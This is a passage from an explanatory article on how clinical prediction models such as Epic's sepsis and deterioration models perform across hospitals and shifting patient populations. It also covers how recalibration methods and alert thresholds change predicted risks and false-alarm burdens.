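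A high PPV may not be enough to keep staff interested in the alerts either. The hospital clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed were willing to tolerate false alarms for something as serious as sepsis, but said they rarely learned anything new from the alerts. In the children's intensive care unit with the recurring alerts, the system often fired after clinicians had already recognized severe sepsis. Such an alert counts as a true positive in every table above, but it takes up a nurse's time without helping the patient.

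## Sepsis alerts in hospitals with different and changing patients

Hundreds of US hospitals run Epic's sepsis model, so researchers can compare how it performs in very different groups of patients. Epic released the first version, a logistic regression, in 2018. The second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency department visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital that receives complex referrals. Emory Healthcare contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital. At each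 site, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of Sepsis-3 encounters before sepsis onset.

| Site | Sepsis incidence | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Number needed to evaluate | False alarms per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 5.0 | 39 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 4.0 | 58 |
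| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 7.7 | 163 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 3.8 | 112 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The two sites with the most sepsis had the most false alarms, though Michigan had more false alarms than Oregon despite a lower incidence of sepsis.

The results look more like covariate shift than label shift, with more patients in Oregon and at Michigan who look ill but never develop sepsis. Under label shift, MetroHealth's specificity of 96% would have held in Oregon, and staff there would have had 37 false alarms per 1,000 encounters and a PPV of about 51%, instead of 112 and 26%.

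But each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so the four sites ran four different versions, and the researchers then set a separate threshold for each. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how the untuned model would have performed. Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 without tuning and found an AUROC of 0.86, which is within the range of the tuned sites, so it is unclear how much tuning helps.

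Each site's threshold was set to give 60% sensitivity, so every site misses 40% of its cases. If sepsis is harder to recognize at one site, that site therefore has more false alarms rather than more missed cases. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught less than 60% of its cases.

Michigan's threshold of 14 is surprisingly low, because tuning a model to a hospital with more sepsis should, if anything, raise its scores. Many Michigan patients who later developed sepsis evidently never got a high score.

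### Why Michigan and Oregon had more false alarms

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when it begins during a hospital stay. They also point to the more complex patients at the two academic hospitals, who stayed longer and received more scores. Their results by prediction help separate these explanations. In the table below, specificity by prediction is the share of scores not followed by sepsis within four hours that were below the threshold.

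| Site | Sepsis cases beginning in the emergency department | Median scores per patient | Specificity by encounter | Specificity by prediction | AUROC by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | 60% | 11 | 96% | 96% | 0.86 |
| Emory | 72% | 16 | 94% | 97% | 0.86 |
| Michigan | 39% | 93 | 83% | 96% | 0.75 |
| Oregon | 44% | 83 | 88% | 93% | 0.82 |

At both Michigan and MetroHealth, about 4% of the scores not followed by sepsis reached the threshold. With a score every 15 minutes, that is roughly four false alarms per patient-day. The typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan but only 11 at MetroHealth, so longer stays at Michigan may explain much of the fourfold difference in false alarms per encounter.

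The AUROC by prediction is also lower at Michigan, so longer stays are not the whole explanation. Among scores followed by sepsis within four hours, 25% were above the threshold at Michigan, compared with 37% at MetroHealth. This fits the idea that sepsis beginning in the hospital is harder to predict.

Counting by prediction also gives a much higher number needed to evaluate. With a 12-hour window, it was 21 at MetroHealth, 22 at Emory, 26 in Oregon and 35 at Michigan. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially but the PPV remained low.

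Their third explanation concerns blood tests. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. At Michigan, the exclusion lowered sepsis incidence from 5.9% to 4.1%. If the excluded cases count as missed, sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. How quickly a hospital draws blood can affect both its measured event rate and the number of patients the model can help.

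The alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look better. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify suspected infection. Wong and colleagues are somewhat reassured because sepsis incidence stayed at its historical level and all four sites already had alerts from version 1.

The researchers also tested whether the model flagged only sepsis that clinicians already suspected. When they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Among the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan, which had the longest lead of any site but the lowest proportion of correct alerts.

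### Nine hospitals with the same coefficients

Version 1 comes closer to a frozen model because, as Dutta and colleagues note, its coefficients were fixed. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues compared its performance at nine hospitals in one network, in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023). Their data covered more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the figures for each hospital:

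| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis rate** | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| **AUROC** | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

At the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, the model ranked patients little better than chance. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but only −0.21 without those two, so the evidence for a steady trend is weak.

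The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several health conditions. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers suggest this may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. They also suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

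Label shift alone cannot explain these differences, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Covariate shift can lower the AUROC, but a model with correct predictions would fall to 0.54 only if nearly all patients had almost the same risk of sepsis, which is implausible in a hospital with 233,875 encounters. It is more likely that the model's coefficients did not fit this hospital's patients and that signs that pointed to sepsis elsewhere often had other causes there.

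### What Michigan counted as sepsis

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at Michigan had already found problems with version 1. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. Patel and colleagues report that at a threshold of 6, it had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, that is about 22 true alerts, 159 false alarms and 44 missed cases.

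The PPV of 12% at Michigan was nearly twice the event rate there, but the same PPV would be no better than chance at the two hospitals in the nine-hospital comparison that had a sepsis rate of 12%.

The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic developed the model on cases billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

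This change in measurement would probably have lowered the AUROC even if Michigan's patients had been just like those in Epic's data, so the drop is not evidence that the patients differed.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6.

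Version 2 later produced almost the same number of false alarms at Michigan (163 per 1,000 encounters) while catching 60% of cases instead of 33%. Its PPV was nevertheless only 13%, hardly better than version 1's, because the measured sepsis rate was lower. At the earlier rate of 6.6%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is only approximate.)

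### Fewer patients, more alerts

A hospital's patient mix can also change within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted version 1's alerts at hospitals in four health systems as the covid-19 pandemic began. They kept the threshold at 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Each row below gives daily figures for one week, timed relative to each hospital's first covid-19 case.

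| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. If nurses spent 5 minutes on the first assessment for each alert, their total time across the 24 hospitals would have risen from 79 to 114 hours a day. A nurse with the same number of patients as before would have received more than twice as many alerts.

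Wong and colleagues attribute the larger share of patients with alerts to canceled elective surgery and to more severe illness among the patients who remained. The counts show that both must have contributed. If none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The absence of healthier patients can therefore explain at most a rise from 9% to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day required patients who looked sicker than the earlier ones, presumably including many with covid-19. Consistent with this, daily alerts rose by 321 between the second and third weeks, while the number of patients barely changed.

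Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first covid-19 hospitalization. Alert counts rose around the same time. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller hospitals varied more.

The study cannot show whether the extra alerts were false, because the researchers measured neither the model's accuracy nor the sepsis rate. Suppose 12% of alerts were true before the pandemic. False alarms would have risen from about 840 to 1,200 a day if that share stayed the same, but fallen if it rose above 38%. Wong and colleagues point out that even true alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infection.

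Since the model was frozen, the mix of patients must have changed. Label shift probably doesn't explain most of that change. Under label shift, the share of patients with alerts rises by the increase in the event rate multiplied by Youden's index. The sepsis rate would have to rise by 12 percentage points to produce a 12-point rise in alerts, even with a perfect model. With the sensitivity and specificity that Singh's team found for version 1, Youden's index is only 0.16, and the sepsis rate would have to rise by about 75 points. The sensitivity and specificity are per hospitalization and the alert counts are per day, so 75 is a rough estimate, but it is far too large to be plausible.

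Pure covariate shift is doubtful too. Covid-19 may well have changed the risk of sepsis for a given set of vital signs, because it gave many patients fevers and breathing problems without a bacterial infection.

### A deterioration index among covid-19 patients

The covid-19 patients themselves had a very high event rate. In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2021), Singh, Valley and colleagues tested another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, on 392 covid-19 hospitalizations at Michigan. Epic had developed the model, which scores patients from 0 to 100, on data from 2012 to 2016. Clinicians at Michigan did not see the scores. In 103 of the hospitalizations (26%), the patient needed intensive care or mechanical ventilation, or died.

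The AUROC was 0.79. At a threshold of 68.8, the index would have flagged 14% of the patients, with a PPV of 74% (about 1.4 alerts for each true case), a sensitivity of 39% and a median lead time of 24 hours. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, this works out to about 102 true alerts, 36 false alarms and 161 missed events.

These results probably make the index look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the threshold after looking at its performance in the same patients. They also excluded 215 encounters in which patients went directly to intensive care.

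For comparison, Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, tested the index on Michigan patients with and without covid-19. Patel and colleagues report event rates of 20.6% and 4.2%, respectively. The AUROC was 0.80 in both groups.

An event rate five times as high with the same AUROC is consistent with label shift. If the sensitivity and specificity from Singh and colleagues' cohort also held at an event rate of 4.2%, the PPV would be about 26% instead of 74%. The high PPV among covid-19 patients would then be due much more to their event rate than to the index performing especially well.

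However, an equal AUROC does not prove label shift. Covid-19 often causes rapid respiratory decline, so patients about to deteriorate from it probably differ from other patients about to deteriorate. Mu and colleagues, whose 2022 results Patel and colleagues include, tested the index on 500 covid-19 patients with a similar event rate (24.6%) and found an AUROC of only 0.63.

Singh and colleagues found that Epic's index systematically overestimated risk when they read its scores as probabilities. A well-calibrated model would instead underestimate risk after label shift to a higher event rate. The overestimate is more striking because they counted events during the whole hospitalization, while Epic designed the index to predict events within 12 to 38 hours. But they did not know whether a score of 70 was ever supposed to mean a 70% risk. If it was not, the overestimate may have existed before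 the pandemic and have nothing to do with covid-19.

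## Recalibrating the model for the new cohort

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks to fit a new cohort without building a new model. The simplest method needs only the local event rate, while the most demanding need recorded outcomes from hundreds or thousands of local patients. Methods that use little data rely on an assumption about why the event rate is higher, and they can make good predictions worse when the assumption is wrong.

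### With only the local event rate

Under label shift, a hospital can correct every prediction with the formula already derived from Bayes' rule:

corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds − log-odds of old event rate + log-odds of new event rate

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives a version for more than two possible outcomes. It multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

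The old event rate must be the rate in the model's training data, which can differ from the rate among real patients. *A clinical prediction model for predicting the surgical site infection* used equal numbers of patients with and without an infection after surgery for broken bones, although only about 8% of such patients in Tehran got one. The researchers therefore subtracted 2.44 from the model's constant, so that a prediction of 50% became 8%. The formula is well justified here because sampling patients by outcome creates label shift.

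It is less certain to work between hospitals. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built it into a web tool for their antibiotic-resistance models, where users can enter their own hospital's resistance rate. In the tests described earlier, adjusting with the true local rate reduced the average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.037 in the five comparisons where resistance rates clearly differed, and from 0.044 to 0.033 across all 20, so most of the error remained.

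Godau and colleagues combined the correction for prevalence with a correction for errors the model already had. Their method multiplies a network's raw scores by one number and adds a separate number for each class. It fits these numbers on labeled development images, weighting each class according to its expected frequency in the new setting, so users need only an estimate of that frequency from the new setting. In their 30 image classification tasks, this kept the calibration error close to zero even in the most unbalanced test sets. In the 24 tasks with two classes, it reduced the share of misclassified images by an average of 25% compared with the uncorrected networks. The results were similar when the researchers entered slightly wrong frequencies. However, they say users must first check that the disease causes the appearance of the image.

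Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, failed in the same experiments. It divides every prediction's log-odds by the same positive number, which can make predictions more or less extreme but cannot move a risk across 50%. It therefore could not raise the two-group model's 41% to 81%.

The formula does the most harm when the original predictions are already correct. Under covariate shift in the second hospital, it would change correct predictions of 1% and 41% to 6% and 81%. The model would then predict 513 events per 1,000 patients when only 250 occur.

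### Estimating the event rate without outcomes

A hospital may not know its event rate, for instance because the outcome takes two years to appear. Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate it from the model's predictions for new patients. They use expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data, and treat the unknown outcomes as the missing data.

1. Start with the development cohort's event rate as a first guess.
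2. Correct every new patient's predicted risk with the formula above, using the current guess as the new event rate.
3. Average the corrected risks and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the two-group example under label shift, the successive guesses at the event rate are 5%, 11%, 17%, 21%, 23% and 24%, and they settle at 25%. The method works because, under label shift, only one event rate is consistent with a given set of predictions. The high-risk group contains 82% of patients with the event and 6.2% of the others, so it can make up 25.2% of the cohort only if the event rate is 25%. An older method uses the same relationship to calculate the event rate directly from the share of patients the model classifies as positive.

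Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of cases from two classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of cases. At a true rate of 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the older method. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods erred toward the training rate of 50%, probably because the network's probabilities were imperfect. Even so, at a true rate of 10%, the EM correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate.

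*The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (Saerens and Decaestecker, 2022), written by two of the method's inventors, reviews its weaknesses. The method sometimes overadjusts, and it can get stuck on an answer that puts every case in the same class. Once the estimated event rate reaches 0%, for example, every corrected risk is 0% and so is the next estimate. The method also needs a model whose probabilities were accurate in the development cohort.

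A wrong assumption about the shift does far more damage. If covariate shift raises the event rate to 25%, the high-risk group makes up 60% of patients, and EM would fit this mix by changing only the event rate. Its estimate would settle at 71%, giving patients with a true risk of 1% a corrected risk of 32%. If patients' risks rise while their recorded data stay the same, EM's estimate stays at 5%.

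Saerens and colleagues also provide a statistical test for a change in the event rate. On their artificial data, it was significant in all ten runs at every changed rate and in none at the original rate. But the test also assumes label shift. It would give a significant result for the covariate shift above, so a hospital cannot use it to determine whether the correction is appropriate.

### A shortcut that corrects too little

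Once a hospital has counted its events, it can compare the event rate with the model's average prediction. An appealing shortcut is to multiply every patient's odds by the ratio of the two:

factor = odds of the observed event rate / odds of the mean predicted risk

Under label shift, the two-group model's mean prediction in the second hospital is 11%, but 25% of patients have the event. Dividing the odds of the observed rate by the odds of the mean prediction gives a factor of 2.68. Multiplying the odds of each prediction by this factor raises the predictions from 1% and 41% to 3% and 65%, but their average is still only 18%. The correct factor is 6.33, the ratio of the event odds in the new cohort to those in the original cohort.

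Multiplying the odds by 2.68 would raise a predicted risk of 11% to 25%. However, every patient has a predicted risk of either 1% or 41%, and the same factor raises those risks by fewer percentage points on average. Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, prove that the shortcut corrects too little whenever predicted risks vary between patients. The error is larger for models whose predictions are more spread out, which tend to be the ones with good discrimination.

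Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a model for pain after surgery. Janssen and colleagues developed the model on patients of whom 62.0% had the outcome, then applied it to a sample in which 36.1% did. The mean prediction in that sample was 57.7%, so the shortcut gave a factor of 0.414, which Janssen and colleagues found greatly improved calibration. Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated from the published calibration plot how widely the predictions varied, and arrived at a factor of 0.375. For a patient with a predicted risk of 60%, this factor gives a corrected risk of 36% instead of 38%. The error is small here, which may be why it went unnoticed.

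The new factor comes from an approximation for researchers who have only summary figures. It uses the variance of the predicted risks, *v*, as well as their mean, *m*. For an observed event rate *r*, one solves this equation for the factor *x*:

*xm* / *D* + *x*(1 − *x*)*v* / *D*³ = *r*, where *D* = 1 − *m* + *xm*

Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the approximation on a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using 571 patients who had not had one before. The correct factor was 0.358, the shortcut gave 0.403 and the approximation gave 0.362. But the approximation can overshoot when predictions form two distant clusters. In the two-group example, it gives a factor of about 13, twice the correct one, and raises the mean prediction to 32%. Anyone with the individual predictions can avoid this problem by trying different factors until the mean prediction matches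 the event rate.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also object to using the ratio of the two cohorts' event odds. Whether they are right depends on why the event rate changed. The ratio is exact under label shift, but it is too small if every patient's odds rise by the same factor and the mix of patients stays the same. For example, tripling every patient's odds in the first hospital raises its event rate from 5% to 9.4%, so the ratio of the event odds is about 2 instead of 3.

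### Refitting the intercept

With individual predictions and outcomes from local patients, a hospital can estimate the calibration intercept, *a*, by logistic regression and add it to every prediction:

log-odds of the true risk = *a* + predicted log-odds

The method assumes that every prediction is wrong by the same amount on the log-odds scale, whatever the reason.

The table compares the methods on the two-group model. In the last column, the odds have tripled for every patient in the first hospital.

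| | Label shift to 25% | Covariate shift to 25% | Odds tripled, event rate 9.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 6% and 81% | 1% and 41% | 3% and 68% |
| No correction | 1% and 41% | 1% and 41% | 1% and 41% |
| Known event rate | 6% and 81% | 6% and 81% | 2% and 58% |
| Event rate estimated by EM | 6% and 81% | 32% and 97% | 1% and 41% |
| Observed over mean predicted odds | 3% and 65% | 1% and 41% | 2% and 58% |
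| Refitted intercept | 6% and 81% | 1% and 41% | 3% and 68% |

Only refitting the intercept is correct in all three cases, but the comparison favors it because each error is the same for every patient on the log-odds scale. The figures also assume unlimited data. Under label shift, a sample of 100 patients from the second hospital would include about 25 with the event, and chance alone could put the estimated factor between about 3 and 13, when the correct value is 6.33. With 1,000 patients, the range is about 5 to 8.

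Refitting the intercept does not change the calibration slope. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, will have medium or giant coronary artery aneurysms. These aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of children in the development cohort in Suzhou and in 9.7% of the 443 children in the external cohort in Fuzhou. The model predicted almost five times as many cases in Fuzhou as occurred. Refitting the intercept made the predicted total match the observed total, but the slope stayed at about 0.7, and the model still overestimated risk for children with predictions above 20%.

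Zhang and colleagues blame the different event rates for the poor calibration, but a rise from 2.4% to 9.7% should have made the predictions too low. The main cause must be the training data, in which they had artificially raised the share of children with aneurysms to 49%. Correcting only for this would have given a predicted event rate of roughly 3% in Fuzhou, about a third of the true rate. The new intercept corrected both errors at once, so the recalibrated results don't show that there were two.

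### Refitting the slope or the whole curve

When predictions are also too extreme or not extreme enough, a hospital can correct them with Platt scaling, which uses the same line used to measure the calibration slope (*a* + *b* × predicted log-odds). This requires outcomes from patients across a wide range of predicted risk and assumes that the error follows a straight line on the log-odds scale. In the earlier example that combined overfitting with label shift, the model predicted 1% and 41% for two groups of patients whose true risks were 11% and 75%. Refitting only the intercept gives 8% and 86%, which corrects the average but leaves both groups' risks wrong. Platt scaling, with *a* = 1.36 and *b* = 0.74, corrects both.

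Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction never means a lower risk, not that the relationship is a straight line. It sorts patients by predicted risk and replaces the predictions with observed event frequencies. Wherever a group with higher predictions has a lower event frequency than the group below it, the method merges the two. The resulting step function can fit any pattern of error consistent with that assumption, but it can also fit chance variation in the data.

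In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bondade (2026) compared the two methods on a model that predicts whether people with mild memory or thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within four years. Here the event rate fell, from 50.6% in the development cohort to 17.8% among 411 later patients. Bondade recalibrated the model on about 205 of the later patients and tested it on the other 206. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better.

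| | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 1.72 | 0.140 |
| Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.117 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.14 | 0.120 |

The original predictions had a slope above 1, which means they were not extreme enough, although Bondade describes them as overconfident. Platt scaling then made them too extreme, though the confidence interval for the new slope (0.45 to 1.00) just includes 1. With an event rate of 17.8%, the recalibration half would have contained only about 36 events.

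Isotonic regression had almost the same Brier score but a far worse slope, 0.14. This is probably because it assigns a risk of 0% to any group in which nobody happened to have the event. Changing a prediction from 3% to 0% hardly affects the Brier score, but it might matter to someone deciding whether a patient can safely go without follow-up. Bondade recommends Platt scaling for small samples.

Isotonic regression can do much better with more data. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues applied it to 24 models built from Stanford's records, with nearly 2 million culture results, and the median calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.014. The second figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose between correction methods using the same data on which they reported the error.

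### Refitting the model

None of these methods can improve how a model ranks patients, so recalibration could not have fixed Epic's first sepsis model at the hospital where its AUROC was 0.54. Better ranking requires new coefficients or new predictors. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted the intercept. The new patients were older than those in the development cohort, and body mass index and cholesterol are associated with dementia differently at different ages. Platt scaling might have improved the slope, but it could not have corrected the weights of individual predictors.

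A partial refit may be enough. In *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) used data from 1,847 patients to update a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery. They redefined one predictor, re-estimated the coefficient of another and added a new predictor.

A full refit estimates every coefficient from local data:

log-odds of the true risk = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

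Re-estimating all the model's coefficients on local data assumes only that these predictors, in this form, can describe the risk of future local patients. But it discards the information from the development cohort, and with few local events it will overfit and produce predictions that are too extreme.

### When 28 events must do three jobs

Hospitals often need local outcomes to choose an alert threshold and check the finished system, as well as to recalibrate the model. Using the same patients for all three makes the system look better than it is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using a model that predicts death from lung cancer within two years. The new cohort had a lower event rate than the old one and contained 123 patients, 28 of whom died.

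Li and colleagues repeatedly split the cohort at random, using 31 patients to refit the intercept, 31 to set thresholds and 61 to test the result. The system either cleared patients or sent them to a doctor for review. It set its thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past cases to keep the share of wrong answers below a chosen limit, here 10%. An "uncertain" answer does not count as wrong but leads to a review.

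Before recalibration, the system sent every patient for review. Afterward it sent only 43%, but it cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die within two years. The overall error rate stayed at about 9%, because most patients survived and the system was usually right about them. (For a second model, based on features of CT scans, recalibration changed almost nothing.)

Setting a separate threshold for patients who die would protect them better, but this requires at least nine deaths, and a group of 31 patients contained about seven on average. In the 77% of splits with too few deaths, the system cleared almost none of the patients who died, but only because it sent 96% of all patients for review. Using 51 patients instead of 31 to set the thresholds would reduce the chance of having too few deaths to 9%, but would leave 41 patients, with about nine deaths, for testing. Li and colleagues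 conclude that the shortage of events limits the system more than the choice of threshold does.

### The case against automatic recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues object to "reflexive recalibration", meaning adjusting a model as soon as its calibration looks poor, without asking why. They imagine a model for cancer recurrence that was developed at Hospital A and predicts badly at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumors differently. Researchers at B recalibrate it. The new version will be worse than the original at most other hospitals if B's pathology is unusual, and it will soon be worse at B too if B is about to adopt A's methods.

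Changing the outcome definition raises the same problem. In the sepsis study by Dutta and colleagues, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis under the SEP-1 definition and 2.9% under Sepsis-3. A hospital that switched from SEP-1 to Sepsis-3 and recalibrated by the known-event-rate formula would multiply every patient's odds by about 2.5, even though the patients were no sicker. The new probabilities might be correct for Sepsis-3, but a threshold doctors chose for the probability of SEP-1 sepsis would now be applied to the probability of a different outcome.

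Another objection is that nobody has defined how local a correction should be. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that patients in London may differ more from those in northeast England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model separately at each would be impractical. They also criticize researchers who refitted the Framingham heart disease model for Chinese and Indigenous Australian patients without explaining why it had failed. They argue that changing the intercept for one population amounts to adding a coefficient for race.

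Others argue for updating the model promptly because patients need accurate risks now. Van Calster and colleagues recommend considering an update whenever a validation shows poor calibration. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, goes further and says that regular updating and local recalibration "should be the rule, not the exception", because treatments such as statins and newer diabetes drugs keep changing patients' risks. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may lack the expertise and data to find the cause of poor calibration. They accept recalibration once someone has looked into the cause, and they consider even a partial explanation useful.

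The cause of miscalibration is sometimes quick to find. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* reports calibration intercepts of −1.02, −1.98 and −1.49 in three groups of patients. Each was close to the log-odds of the event rate in its group, which is the error expected from a model trained as if half the patients had the event. The researchers had weighted the training data this way, so they could identify the weighting as the cause from the size of the error.

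A hospital that corrects its predictions from the event rate alone is assuming why the rate changed, and the correction is only as good as that assumption. With enough local outcomes, a hospital may be able to refit the intercept without knowing the cause, but the cause still determines how long the correction will last. If an influenza wave raised the event rate from 5% to 25% by label shift, a hospital that recalibrated during the wave would have accurate predictions until the wave ended. After that, the model would predict 136 events per 1,000 patients when only 50 occurred.

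## Choosing the alert threshold again

Recalibration changes patients' predicted risks but not their order, except that isotonic regression can create ties. The system will therefore flag different patients only if the threshold falls at a different point in that order. A hospital can keep flagging the same patients by converting its old threshold to the new scale. Leaving the threshold at the same number may flag many more patients or many fewer.

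The two-group model doesn't show why this choice matters. Under label shift, recalibration raises its predictions from 1% and 41% to 6% and 81%, so a 10% threshold flags only the higher-risk group both before and after. Real models also give some patients predictions in between, and the alerts that change are for those patients.

### Keeping the same patients flagged

Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, adjusted their threshold. Their neural network uses an electrocardiogram to detect whether the heart's main chamber pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. In an external cohort of 4,092 patients, 8.7% had the condition, but the average predicted risk was 28.4%. The predictions were too high because the researchers had given patients with the condition extra weight in training, not because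 the event rate had changed between cohorts. The calibration intercept was −2.01 and the slope was 1.06, so the predictions were too high by a nearly constant amount on the log-odds scale.

Platt scaling, fitted on other patients, lowered the average prediction to 8.6%. Ozek and colleagues moved the alert threshold from 45% on the old scale to the equivalent point on the new one. The model still flagged the same patients, with a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0%.

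The calibration intercept implies that an original prediction of 45% corresponds to a true risk of about 10%. If the researchers had left the threshold at 45% after recalibrating, the system would have alerted only for patients whose original prediction was above about 86%. Translating the threshold to about 10% was sensible because the original predictions overstated risk.

### Keeping the same risk threshold

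When the event becomes more common, the error runs the other way, and keeping the number fixed adds alerts. Suppose a model gives every patient a score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for patients without the event and 1.5 for patients with it. The AUROC is 0.86. In the first hospital, where the event rate is 5%, the correct prediction is:

log-odds of the event = 1.5 × score − 4.07

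Before recalibration, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a score of 1.25. The second hospital has a higher event rate, 25%. Under label shift, the distributions of scores among patients with and without the event stay the same, but the model's constant should rise by 1.85, to −2.22. After recalibration, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a score of only 0.02.

| Per 1,000 patients, threshold 10% | First hospital, 5% | Second hospital, 25%, frozen model | Second hospital, 25%, recalibrated |
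|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the original scale | 10% | 10% | 1.7% |
| True risk at the cut-off | 10% | 41% | 10% |
| Alerts | 131 | 229 | 602 |
| True alerts | 30 | 150 | 233 |
| False alarms | 101 | 79 | 370 |
| Missed events | 20 | 100 | 17 |
| PPV | 23% | 65% | 39% |

(Counts are rounded separately, so some do not add up exactly.)

Correcting the probabilities multiplies the alerts by 2.6 and the false alarms by almost five. At 5 minutes per alert, the first assessments take 50 hours instead of 19. Staff used to a PPV of 65% would see it drop to 39%, and they might well conclude that the update had made the model worse. But the 373 extra alerts include 83 patients who will have the event, so there are about 3.5 false alarms for each additional event found, which is below the maximum of nine that a 10% threshold allows.

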